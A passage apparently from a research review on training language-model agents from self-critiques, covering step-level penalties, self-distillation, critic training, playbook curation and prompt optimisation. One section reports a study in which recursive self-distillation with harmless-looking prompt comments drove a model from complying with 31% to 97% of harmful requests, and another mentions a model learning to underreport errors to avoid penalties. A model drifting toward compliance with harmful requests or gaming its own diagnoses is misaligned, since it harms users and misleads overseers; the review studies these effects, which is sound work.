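FAULT fits β to best explain which attempts succeeded over many tasks. For example, if β is −10, an attempt with no such errors beats one with an error in every tenth step about 73% of the time. A more negative β means a larger penalty. Errors with a positive β receive no penalty, which keeps the agent from being penalized for some harmless actions that the diagnoser wrongly labels as errors. FAULT scales the penalties so that the largest is 1 and updates them every ten training steps.

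These penalties reflect how strongly a behaviour is associated with failure, not whether it causes failure. An agent that is already lost may repeat the same search many times, so repetition will predict failure even if the real mistake came earlier. FAULT would then penalise the repetition rather than the mistake that led to it.

The total penalty for an attempt depends on its error rates and their prices:

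penalty = λ × min(1, Σ price × error rate)

Suppose a ten-step attempt contains two errors, one with a penalty weight of 0.4 and the other with a penalty weight of 1. Each has a rate of 0.1, so the weighted sum of the rates is 0.14. If λ, the strength of the penalties, is 0.5, the total penalty is 0.07. The step with the lower-weight error receives 0.02 of it, and the step with the other error receives 0.05. FAULT subtracts these amounts from the rewards for those steps before it compares the attempts.

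A cap keeps the total penalty smaller than the difference in reward between success and failure, so steps in a successful attempt score higher overall than steps in a failed one, however many errors the diagnoser reports. The penalties also increase early in training and then fall to zero, so the last updates depend almost entirely on outcomes. The model gets no direct reward for its diagnoses, because it could otherwise learn to avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors.

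### How well FAULT worked

On ALFWorld, FAULT produced a usable training signal in 95% of groups. GiGPO, which compares attempts that pass through similar situations, produced one in 72%, and GRPO in 41%. A signal counted as usable if scores within a group differed by more than 5% of the method's usual difference in mixed groups. Random penalties would also make scores differ, so this measure doesn't show that the differences were correct. The test of where the penalties fell is more informative.

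For that test, another language model read 300 failed attempts and marked the decisive error in each. The researchers ranked the steps of each attempt by the size of their penalty. An attempt scored 1 if the marked step ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if it ranked third, and so on, with one step of tolerance. FAULT averaged 0.494, compared with 0.303 for GiGPO and 0.266 for random ranking. Its largest penalty fell exactly on the marked step in only 82 of the 300 attempts (27%). Mistakes by the model that marked the errors could move these figures in either direction.

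The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. SEED is another method that trains a model on lessons drawn from finished attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop score | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.8 | 39.7% |
| GRPO after diagnosis training | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO after diagnosis training | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| SEED | 84.3% | 86.2 | 44.4% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

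FAULT beat plain GRPO by 41.7 points on ALFWorld, but 22.3 of those points came with the initial training on GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses. That training also included a few examples of successful actions, so learning to diagnose may not explain all of the 22.3 points. The other 19.4 points are the better estimate of what FAULT added. On WebShop, FAULT had the highest average score, but SEED completed more purchases perfectly (74.2% to 71.5%).

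On search questions, FAULT did worse than both methods that started from the same diagnosis training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step credit matters less when an attempt has at most four steps, because any mistake is close to the final outcome. This is plausible, since FAULT's advantage shrank as the step limit fell from 30 in ALFWorld to 15 in WebShop and 4 in search, although these tasks also differ in other ways.

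Which safeguards mattered is unclear. Removing the cap while keeping the original penalty amounts gave a score of 89.6% on ALFWorld, about two fewer tasks solved than with the full method. Keeping the penalties at constant strength lowered the score to 79.1%. A version with constant penalties and a frozen diagnoser scored 82.8%, which does not support the idea that the diagnoser should keep changing with the agent. The researchers warn that these runs are not matched controls.

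At the start, the diagnoser placed the main error within two steps of GPT-5.6 Sol's answer on only 48% of held-out attempts, below the researchers' target of 60%. But it showed little sign of getting worse as its weights changed. Over 160 updates, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's broad error categories that it found rose from 66% to 71%, and the rate of errors outside the fixed list fell from 32% to 16%. These results come from a single run, and agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol is only a proxy for accuracy.

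### Do errors in weights compound differently?

A stored lesson affects the agent only when the agent reads it, whereas a change to the weights can affect every task, including tasks unlike the ones that produced it. This difference matters most when the changed model is used as the next teacher.

Suppose an unwanted behaviour has a 1% chance of occurring, and a misleading critique in the teacher's prompt adds 0.5 to its log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). A student that fully matches a frozen teacher ends up at about 1.6% and stays there. If the student then becomes the teacher and reads the same critique, the critique adds another 0.5. After ten rounds, the chance is about 60%, even though each round made only a small change to the log-odds and the critique never became more misleading.

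*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, by Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), reports this kind of growth. The teacher's prompt contained a harmless comment, such as "Excellent", and the student learned to match the teacher without seeing the comment. The student then became the teacher for the next round. The models initially refused or safely answered all 20 harmful requests used in training. On a separate benchmark, Qwen3-14B initially complied with 31% of harmful requests. This rose to 97% when it trained on text the teacher had written, and still rose to around 50% when it trained on text the student had written.

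The effect grew with model size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the comment slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the change. Neither a comment telling the model not to help nor randomly chosen harmless requests produced the effect, but harmless requests selected for the purpose did.

The experiment shows that a small influence can grow in the weights over successive rounds even when each piece of feedback looks harmless. However, it did not test self-critique, and the comments contained no diagnosis. No outcome signal corrected the model, and the reported scores come from the stage of training where the harm was greatest. An agent that also learns from real outcomes has some protection, at least against errors that lower its success rate.

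When models rewrote stored skills 30 times, the losses slowed as the documents approached what the models would have written anyway. The models' habits were fixed, which roughly limited the damage. Training that changes the weights can also change those habits, so the same limit may not apply.

Weights are also harder to repair. Developers can restore an earlier version of the model, but they lose everything useful it has learned since. Keeping the critiques as text helps with auditing, though it doesn't undo their effects. RESD, for example, deletes a playbook entry once the model has marked it harmful at least as often as helpful. By then, the entry may have shaped the self-teacher's predictions through many updates, and deleting it leaves those updates in place.

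## Does more detailed feedback produce better critiques?

Wrong critiques are hard to undo once a model has trained on them, so they are worth improving before training by giving the critic more detailed feedback than a pass or fail. How much this helps depends on whether the critic lacks evidence or misreads the evidence it has.

### What each kind of feedback settles

If an agent is told only that it failed, any step of its attempt could be at fault. A graded score also tells it how far the attempt fell short. A failed test identifies a specific wrong result, which narrows the search to the steps that could have produced it. If the feedback names the faulty step, the agent only has to find a better action, and if the feedback includes a correction, it doesn't have to do that either. A reference solution gives a complete sequence of correct actions, but it doesn't show where the agent's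 attempt went wrong, because a different approach can also be correct.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much these differences matter. In its example, an agent must find a hidden solution of L steps, with n options for each step. The paper measures difficulty by the "transfer eluder dimension", the length of the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier attempts never determines the next attempt's reward. The last column gives this dimension for five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

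| Feedback | Difficulty grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | nᴸ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | n × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

In the example, a score that counts the correct steps would also reduce the number of attempts to about 50, because the agent could change one step at a time and see how the score changes. This method requires many retries with everything else held fixed.

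These results assume that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no false account of the task fits the feedback better than the true one. They also assume that the agent can tell whether an explanation is consistent with the feedback. Self-critiques can violate both assumptions. For example, if a critic always blames the same step when that step didn't cause the failure, more of its feedback only makes the agent more confident in the mistake.

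Xu and colleagues also built an agent that considers several explanations at once. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest possible reward. In Battleship and Minesweeper, this agent earned more reward than one that wrote a single explanation and followed it.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes written feedback as more informative than a numerical reward and easier to produce than a full demonstration.

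Longer feedback can convey more, as *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out, but it can also be worse. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a system that searches for better versions of the code and prompts around a language model. On a text-classification task, the best version it found reached 41.0% accuracy when the search used only scores, 34.9% when it also used written summaries, and 57.0% when it used full records of each example. The suggested explanation is that the summaries hid which of several model calls had failed. The comparison covers only one synthetic task, so the six-point loss may be due to chance, but the larger gain from full records suggests that a critic should see the original log where possible.

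### One solver, three kinds of feedback

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested how the form of feedback affects training. Their solver was Qwen3-1.7B, and its tasks were maths problems that it usually got wrong. They trained it in three ways:

- With GRPO, the solver learned only from whether each answer was right.
- With a reference solution, it learned by self-distillation, as in SDPO, from a self-teacher that had read the solution.
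- With an aligned critique, the self-teacher instead read comments on the solver's own attempt.

A much larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the aligned critiques with the reference solution in its prompt. It copied the solver's correct steps almost word for word. It then replaced the first wrong step, without quoting it, with a correct one in the same style and completed the solution.

The solver then answered each of 30 test problems 12 times:

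| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Aligned critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Average accuracy was 16.11 points higher with the aligned critique than with GRPO, and 5.27 points higher than with self-distillation on reference solutions. About two thirds of the lead over GRPO therefore came with the switch to self-distillation, and alignment added the rest.

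That 5.27-point gain is 19 more correct answers out of 360, and a few problems could account for it. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to choose the best checkpoint separately for each method and measure. At the end of training, the self-distillation methods led GRPO by only about 8 points.

The aligned critique ended with a complete solution, so it contained at least as much of the answer as the reference did. The experiment therefore compares two ways of presenting a solution more than it compares detailed and sparse feedback.

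### Why the reference spreads the blame

Kara and Ersoy plotted the credit that each token received from self-distillation in individual attempts. In an entirely correct attempt, the reference solution lowered the probability of nearly every token because it used different wording and a different method. Training on those credits would push the solver away from sound reasoning. The aligned critique raised the probabilities instead. In an attempt with an error, it raised the probabilities of tokens before the faulty step and sharply lowered those just after it.

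Small changes to the critique removed this pattern. When the critic quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the credit became mostly positive, even on that step. When the critic wrote only that the solution was correct, without repeating the steps, the credit on the solution's steps became negative.

Kara and Ersoy suspect that induction heads cause this. These attention heads find an earlier passage resembling the current text and predict that the same words will follow. If they are right, quoting a step would make the model more likely to repeat it, whether the step is correct or wrong. The explanation fits the earlier evidence that models copy wrong answers from their prompts, but Kara and Ersoy base it on a few plotted attempts and did not test it directly. It also implies that some of the benefit comes from copying rather than from a better diagnosis.

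*Beyond Imitation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in averages over many attempts. On three sets of science questions, a self-teacher that had read a correct solution put more pressure on the valid reasoning before an error than on the sentence containing it.

In their remedy, the model writes its own critique. It compares a failed attempt with the shortest successful one from the same group, quotes the first faulty sentence, and explains how to repair the reasoning. The self-teacher reads only the explanation, and training leaves everything before the quoted sentence alone. Averaged over four science subjects and a tool-use test, the method beat both GRPO and SDPO:

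| Model | GRPO | SDPO | Own critique | Raw solution instead of critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.9% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 50.3% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

In the last column, training still began at the faulty sentence, so the loss of 2 to 5 points comes from replacing the explanation with the solution. This result is better evidence for self-critique than the experiment with QwQ-32B, because the critic and the solver are the same model. The method still needs a successful attempt, so it can't help when every attempt in the group fails.

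### Critiques against placebos

Maniparambil and colleagues examined the same contrast in October 2026. Their self-teacher barely reacted to errors when given the reference solution, but reacted clearly when given a critique by GPT-5.2.

A model's predictions might change simply because its prompt contains a long text that looks like a solution or a critique. To control for this, the researchers also gave the model placebos. The placebo for the reference solution was a similarly long solution to a different problem, and the placebo for the critique was a critique of an attempt at a different problem. The researchers then subtracted the change in predictions under the placebo from the change under the real text to isolate the effect of the content.

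They also checked whether the feedback made the model's mistaken text more or less likely. With Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5.2's critiques lowered the probability of what the model had written just after its first error by 0.54 to 0.90 standard deviations. The effect of the reference ranged from a decrease of 0.14 to an increase of 0.17, so on some problems it made the mistaken continuation more likely. Even averaged over a whole attempt, the reaction to the reference did not reliably separate correct attempts from wrong ones at the same problem.

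The quotation in a critique mainly determined where the self-teacher reacted, and the explanation determined whether the reaction was corrective. On logic puzzles, the full critique lowered the probability of the mistaken continuation by 0.62 standard deviations, the explanation alone by 0.47, and the quotation alone by 0.16. Critiques also made words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after an error. In the review discussed earlier, Robert and Qader warned that a teacher that has read the solution suppresses these words.

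Qwen3-1.7B's own critiques were much weaker, lowering the probability by only 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations. In one printed example, the model listed five "errors" in a logic puzzle, described most of them as correct, and then copied out the reference answer.

Self-written critiques did better in training than this would suggest. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles in which between four and eight people either always lie or always tell the truth. They then tested it on 300 larger puzzles:

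| Training | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| Self-distillation with the reference | 56.7% |
| The same, plus the model's own critiques | 59.3% |
| The same, plus GPT-5 mini's critiques | 60.6% |

The model's own critiques added 2.6 points, about two thirds of the 3.9 points that GPT-5 mini's critiques added. These differences are small for 300 puzzles, and on puzzles of the size used in training, the three self-distillation methods scored within two points of one another. Critiques took up 6% of training time when the model wrote its own and about a fifth when GPT-5 mini wrote them. But every critic had the reference solution, so the two-thirds figure does not estimate what an agent could achieve if it knew only that it had failed.

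### Training a model to write critiques

A critic can also improve with training. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a separate critic to guide the agent. At each step, the agent proposes five actions, and the critic grades each one and suggests changes before the agent acts. GPT-4 wrote the training critiques while looking at an expert's trajectory, and the researchers kept only those from successful attempts. They then trained Llama-3-8B to write similar critiques without seeing the expert's trajectory.

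The table gives average scores on WebShop, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a game of making items from recipes. The agent was also Llama-3-8B.

| Feedback | Untrained agent | Agent trained on expert trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| Numerical ratings of actions | 23.6 | 56.1 |
| The agent's own critiques | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| The trained critic's | 61.4 | 62.2 |

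The agent's own critiques made it worse on average in both cases, by more than 17 points once it had learned the tasks. All the critics used the same format for their critiques, so the difference must have come from the content.

The trained critic's lead over GPT-4o probably comes partly from its training, which drew on expert behaviour in these same environments. Yang and colleagues also took 350 training tasks from ScienceWorld's test set, so some may overlap with the tasks used for evaluation. Much of what the critic supplied was probably knowledge of the tasks, which would explain why it raised the untrained agent's score by 49 points but the trained agent's by only 11. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the trained agent had become worse at using advice. After three rounds of training that included examples of following critiques, the agent reached 74.2 with the critic's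 help.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, removed the expert. One model acts as both solver and critic, and it trains in both roles with rewards from the environment:

critic's reward = 1 if the next attempt succeeds, otherwise the change in score

A critique can earn this reward even when a plain retry would have succeeded without it. The method reduces this problem by comparing critiques only with others written for the same task, so an easy task doesn't make all of its critiques look good, though luck still adds noise to the reward.

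The solver also learns from the attempts that followed a critique, but it will later have to work without one. Training therefore weights each token in those attempts:

weight = P(token | task) / P(token | task, critique)

If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the critique and 0.06 without it, its weight is 0.1. This keeps the solver from imitating choices that make sense only with the critique. It also means the solver learns most slowly from the advice that changed its behaviour most.

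Across ALFWorld, WebShop and four sets of search questions, the method beat GRPO by 7.8 points with Qwen3-4B and 5.0 points with Qwen3-8B, but it beat Critique-GRPO, an existing method that also trains on the model's own critiques, by only 1.1 and 1.2 points. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore came from using critiques, and training the critic added little on these tasks.

To test the critic separately, Lin and colleagues kept the trained 8-billion-parameter solver fixed and varied the critic. In a single attempt, the solver completed 90.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 76.0% of WebShop tasks. With the trained critic's advice, it completed 95.0% and 78.5%. An untrained 32-billion-parameter critic worked about as well (94.5% and 80.0%) but wrote four to nine times as many tokens. The comparison did not include a plain retry or an untrained 8-billion-parameter critic, so it shows that training made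 a small critic useful and brief, but not how much its diagnoses improved. The extra rounds of critique and revision also slow training.

### Training a model to read critiques

Variational policy distillation trains the self-teacher to make better use of feedback. In SDPO, the self-teacher gets no training in how to interpret what it reads. As the student learns the simple corrections, the difference between student and teacher becomes less informative. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* adds a step that trains the teacher on real outcomes, using a score for each attempt:

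score = β × log [P(attempt | question, feedback) / P(attempt | question)]

Apart from the constant β, the score is the sum of the token credits in SDPO. Training raises this score for successful attempts and lowers it for failed ones, so the teacher learns which changes in probability go with success. The student then learns to match the teacher, as before. The student and teacher share weights, and the best results came from updating the teacher once for every five student updates.

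On programming problems with test feedback, the method reached 49.6%, compared with 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO.

The trained teacher also beat SDPO on science questions where the only feedback was the model's critiques of its own failures. As a rough baseline, GRPO scored 69.8% with Qwen3-1.7B and 73.1% with Qwen3-8B in a separate experiment on the same questions. With the smaller model, SDPO scored about two points below GRPO and the trained teacher about two points above it. With the larger model, SDPO beat GRPO by about two points and the trained teacher beat it by about five. The smaller model's critiques therefore seem to have lowered scores until the teacher learned how to use them. The extra training step made runs 30% to 55% longer.

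### Where the detail comes from

In most of these experiments, the critic or its trainer had information that an agent in an unfamiliar environment would lack:

| Study | Who wrote the critiques | Source of the extra detail |
|---|---|---|
| Kara and Ersoy | A 32-billion-parameter model advising a 1.7-billion-parameter one | Reference solution |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | A stronger model, or the solver itself | Reference solution |
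| Zhao and colleagues | The solver itself | A successful attempt |
| Yang and colleagues | A trained critic | Expert trajectories during training |
| Lin and colleagues | The solver itself | Outcomes of later attempts during training |

If a stronger model writes the critique, the experiment measures how well one model can teach another. This is useful to a developer who has such a model, but it doesn't show whether an agent can diagnose its own failures. A reference solution raises a similar problem, since a developer who has one can often train on it directly. The studies closest to sparse reward are the work by Lin and colleagues and the self-critique test of variational policy distillation. Both used outcomes to improve how critiques were used, but over many training attempts rather than from a single failure.

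An agent must also be able to act on good feedback. When researchers applied variational policy distillation to a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, its performance eventually collapsed, though later than it did with SDPO. They suspect that the model could not understand the feedback. On maths problems, plain GRPO did better than both methods, perhaps because slightly wrong guidance can ruin a derivation that has to be right at every step.

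Maniparambil and colleagues found that critiques based on the correct solution roughly doubled a model's success rate on problems at the edge of its ability, but most attempts still failed. They used 19 maths problems that Olmo-3-32B-Think had failed in all eight of its attempts. The model critiqued its failed attempts with the reference solution in its prompt, then used the critiques to resume each attempt from the first sentence it had flagged. It succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 4.3% when it resumed from a fixed point with only a reminder to correct its reasoning.

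## Does repeated feedback average out the errors?

An agent that can't get more detailed feedback may still be able to get more of the same kind. It can critique a failed attempt several times, collect critiques of many attempts, or repeat the task and count its successes. Whether this removes errors depends on where they come from.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose a model estimates how much a stored lesson raises an agent's success rate. Part of its error is random and changes each time the model answers. The rest is bias, which stays the same. If the model averages n independent estimates whose random part has variance σ², then:

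expected squared error = bias² + σ²/n

Averaging shrinks the second term in proportion to 1/n and leaves the first untouched.

Suppose the lesson lowers success by 10 points, but because it sounds sensible, the model's estimates centre on a gain of 5 points. The bias is then 15 points. Suppose also that the random part of the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Estimates averaged | Typical error (root mean square) | Chance that the average favours the lesson |
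|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 points | 60% |
| 4 | 18.0 points | 69% |
| 16 | 15.8 points | 84% |
| 100 | 15.1 points | 99% |

The average becomes more accurate, yet the agent becomes more likely to keep a harmful lesson.

Voting works in a similar way. If a critic names the true faulty step 40% of the time and spreads its other answers over many steps, a vote among enough critiques will pick the right step. But if it names one particular wrong step 45% of the time, extra votes only make that wrong step more likely to win.

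Repeated critiques of the same attempt also can't average out chance events in that attempt. If an agent failed because a tool happened to time out, it could critique the log 20 times without learning that such time-outs are rare. New attempts would average out this kind of luck, but not the model's preference for certain explanations.

### One procedure, very different playbooks

In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck and bias affect playbooks. They studied a version of ACE that never removes lessons, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its whole playbook after each batch of tasks. They tested both on AppWorld, WebShop and ALFWorld, using Qwen models with 27 and 9 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 31 billion. In each setting, they built three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders.

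On AppWorld, the larger Qwen model scored 78.4 out of 100 without a playbook. Three ACE playbooks, each written from unit-test results, changed its score to 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0. Retesting a playbook moved its score by at most 5 points, so noise in the test can't explain the spread. An agent that builds only one playbook can't tell from the text whether it will help or hurt.

Playbooks written from pass-or-fail results were worse. All three lowered the same model's score, one of them by 69.6 points. Much of the damage came from a group of rules about the call that ends every AppWorld task. One rule required the agent always to give a concrete answer in that call, although many tasks should end without one. The agent gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks when its prompt included the group of rules, compared with 37.5% when the prompt left the group out.

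ACE's reviewer, the model that tags lessons as helpful or harmful, marked this rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. Every task ends with the same call, so the rule was relevant to every attempt and kept collecting tags. The reviewer had a record of the agent following the rule, but no matching attempts without it for comparison. The 123 tags therefore repeated one judgment and added almost no evidence that the rule worked. When the reviewer was given the unit test failures, it wrote no such rule.

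The tags were not always this misleading. Most of the tags that the smaller Qwen model gave its harmful groups of lessons were "harmful". Across 81 groups, however, the rank correlation between "helpful" tags and measured effects was only 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Testing lessons with a randomised experiment

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Randomized Block Curation, replaces the reviewer's opinion with the missing comparison:

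1. Software sorts the lessons of a playbook into eight groups, or blocks, by similarity of meaning.
2. The agent works through practice tasks. In each attempt, a coin toss for each block decides whether the agent's prompt includes it.
3. A regression estimates how much each block raises or lowers success, allowing for the difficulty of each task.
4. The method keeps blocks with positive estimates, best first, up to 40% of the original playbook's length.
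5. It repeats this for three playbooks, then tests seven options in fresh practice attempts. These are the three shortened playbooks, the three whole ones and no playbook. The agent uses whichever scores best.

Because coin tosses decide which blocks are included, attempts with a block and attempts without it contain, on average, the same mixture of tasks and other blocks. The difference in success therefore estimates the effect of the block itself, regardless of how a model rates its wording. If a block adds 10 points only when a second block is present, its estimated effect is 5 points, because the second block is present half the time.

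About half of n attempts include any given block. Its estimated effect is the difference between two averages, each over n/2 attempts, so the variance is:

σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n

The variance σ² of a pass-or-fail result is at most 0.25. The AppWorld experiments used 684 practice attempts per playbook, so each block's estimated effect has a variance of at most 0.0015 and a standard error of at most 3.8 percentage points. That error is small enough to detect the block with the harmful answer rule, whose estimated effect was −31.8 points. Every attempt provides evidence about all eight blocks, whereas removing one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many attempts for the same precision.

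The method tests blocks of lessons because the effect of a single lesson is hard to measure. One lesson may well change success by only a percentage point or so, and by the same formula, measuring an effect with a standard error of half a point could take 40,000 attempts. The drawback of grouping is that the agent may lose a good lesson that shares a block with bad ones.

The fresh attempts in the last step also keep luck from making the winner look better than it is, which would happen if the same noisy results were used both to shape a playbook and to evaluate it.

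### What the experiment gained and cost

The table gives average scores over 11 settings with ACE and eight with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

| What the agent reads | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All 19 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Lessons the system rated best | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| Lessons picked at random | 50.9 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
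| Best whole playbook or none, by practice score | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| Randomized Block Curation | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

Selecting by the systems' own ratings worked no better than selecting at random. Randomized Block Curation scored 11.4 points higher than using the whole playbook, but a simpler rule that picked the best of three whole playbooks, or none, came within half a point of it. Most of the benefit therefore came from measuring success before using a playbook, and testing the separate blocks added little on average. Having three playbooks to choose from also helped, since the full method averaged 62.9 with only one.

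Testing blocks mattered more when ACE playbooks grew longer. On AppWorld with unit-test feedback, the larger Qwen model made up to ten passes through the training tasks, but none of its new whole playbooks beat using no playbook in practice. The simpler rule therefore used no playbook and scored 78.4, while Randomized Block Curation found useful blocks inside the harmful playbooks and scored 84.9. Its average lead over nine such settings was 3.1 points. It did little for Dynamic Cheatsheet, perhaps because lessons that a model has rewritten together are hard to separate.

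Compared with having no playbook, the method never lowered an agent's score by more than 0.8 points on ACE, but on Dynamic Cheatsheet it lowered the Gemma model's AppWorld score by 7.1 points. Pham and colleagues attribute most such losses to practice tasks that differed from the final ones. The losses largely disappeared when they chose playbooks using some of the final test tasks and scored them on others.

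Combining the three playbooks might let good lessons outnumber bad ones. Pham and colleagues tried this in four settings, merging near-duplicates and keeping the blocks that tested well. With the usual limit on length, the pooled playbook averaged 41.1, compared with 45.2 for choosing either one whole playbook or none. In one setting, it scored slightly lower than using no playbook, even though the pool included a good one. Some lessons evidently work only alongside others from the same playbook, so pooling playbooks is not like averaging three measurements.

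By the published counts, testing three playbooks and seven final options takes about 3,250 practice attempts on AppWorld, 2,850 on WebShop and 2,780 on ALFWorld. Writing the playbooks adds between 1,350 and 7,500 more. With ACE, the whole process used 1.16 billion tokens per setting on average, compared with 227 million for writing one playbook and using it untested. Shorter playbooks then saved about 74,000 tokens per task, which would offset the extra tokens after roughly 12,600 tasks.

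Longer practice rounds seem unlikely to help much more. Across nine settings, the shortened playbooks' gain over no playbook rose from 8.9 points with a quarter of the practice attempts to 11.0 points with three quarters. The gain then levelled off, by which point random error was no longer the main obstacle.

### How many critiques to read at once

Researchers have also studied repeated feedback in prompt optimisation. In these methods, one model answers a batch of examples, a second critiques the answers, and a third rewrites the first model's instructions. Many researchers call the critiques "textual gradients", after the numerical gradients used to adjust a model's weights. Averaging numerical gradients over a larger batch reduces their random error, but critiques cannot be averaged arithmetically, so a model has to read them together and decide what they have in common.

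Very small batches can lead the optimiser to fix one example at the expense of the rest. *CROP* (Shah, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) optimises prompts for answers that are both correct and short. It reports that with one example per batch, the optimiser often cut reasoning that the model needed, while batches of 128 were stable. The evidence is a set of printed prompts without accuracy figures, and the prompts from the two batch sizes read much alike. A weaker optimiser overfitted to single examples even with batches of 128, so a larger batch doesn't help an optimiser that can't find what the examples have in common.

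In *C-MOP* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on a lie-detection dataset rose by more than 8% as the batch grew from 4 to 128 examples, then stopped improving. Yan and colleagues suspect that large batches produce unfocused or contradictory critiques.

Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, found such contradictions on algebra problems. With batches of 5, results swung widely, and validation accuracy was more than 20 points higher after 56 updates than after 24. When the model had answered all five examples correctly, the critique contained almost no suggestions. Batches of 10 produced specific, usable advice and the best results. With batches of 100, the critiques were long and inconsistent. Early ones recommended more detailed working, while a later one criticized the instructions for encouraging too much detail.

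The best batch size thus ranged from 10 to at least 128, which the length of the examples may partly explain. Ding and colleagues' algebra examples averaged about 900 tokens each, including solutions, so 100 of them fill around 90,000 tokens, while the same number of short statements would give the critic much less to read.

The choice of examples in a batch also matters. In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from instructions that gave 74.1% accuracy. Revising them after a critique of one failed example raised accuracy to 88.9%, while revising them after a critique of a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. The critic suggested harmful changes when asked to improve something that already worked. This was a single illustration, but the paper also reports three further tests. In those, training only on correctly answered examples left accuracy within about two points of its starting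 point, while the full method raised it by 4.5 to 17.8 points.

Learning only from failures brought its own problem. After 12 unchecked updates, accuracy in the illustrated run had fallen from its 88.9% peak to 73.2%, and the instructions had grown to more than 1,000 tokens. The optimiser kept adding procedures for hard cases, which got in the way on easy ones. Xu and colleagues therefore test each revision on four failed examples and 20 drawn from those the original instructions handled correctly:

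score = improvement on failed examples − λ × loss on the other examples

A revision replaces the current instructions only if its score is above zero. The score is the fraction of failures the revision fixes minus λ times the fraction of other cases it breaks. λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per update. Suppose a revision fixes two of the four failures and breaks four of the 20 other cases. At the first update, its score is 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the method accepts it. At the twelfth, λ is 2.6 and the score is −0.02, so the method rejects it. This check added 1.7 to 3.5 points in the three tests.

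### Do critiques behave like gradients?

If critiques worked like gradients, wrong answers in the training examples should make the optimiser's instructions worse. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations. Giving the optimiser wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks, though removing the answers altogether did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles.

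They also ran the optimiser for 100 updates on 30 examples. Accuracy on those examples levelled off after the first pass, whereas ordinary training would gradually fit them too closely. When the examples had consistently wrong answers, the model didn't learn those answers either.

Melcer and colleagues suggest that the optimiser mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or avoiding overlong answers, and seldom learns anything from a particular question. This would explain why wrong answers do little harm. It would also mean further critiques add little, because one batch is enough to produce that advice.

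The study's main comparisons, with 30 runs per version, had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could easily have missed smaller ones. Comparisons with only five runs had a 12% chance of detecting a large effect. The steady accuracy over 100 updates also seems to conflict with the decline Xu and colleagues found after 12. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and Xu and colleagues' optimiser concentrated on failures, which may encourage increasingly specific rules.

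One of the best sets of instructions came from a false critique. In a logic puzzle about which of three people told the truth, the answer for one person could not be determined, but the critic wrongly labelled all three as truthful. From this critique, the optimiser produced the rule that these puzzles always have definite answers and that the model should never answer "unknown". The rule is false, but it raised the score because most of the model's "unknown" answers were wrong.

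Testing revisions helped in this setting, mainly when the optimiser had several to choose from. Picking the best of five revisions at each update worked better than accepting each revision without testing it. Testing a single revision and rejecting it if it did worse did not significantly improve results.

### Carrying feedback over from earlier rounds

Optimisers can also combine feedback across rounds. In numerical training, this is called momentum. Each update includes earlier gradients, with older ones counting for less, so random changes of direction tend to cancel out.

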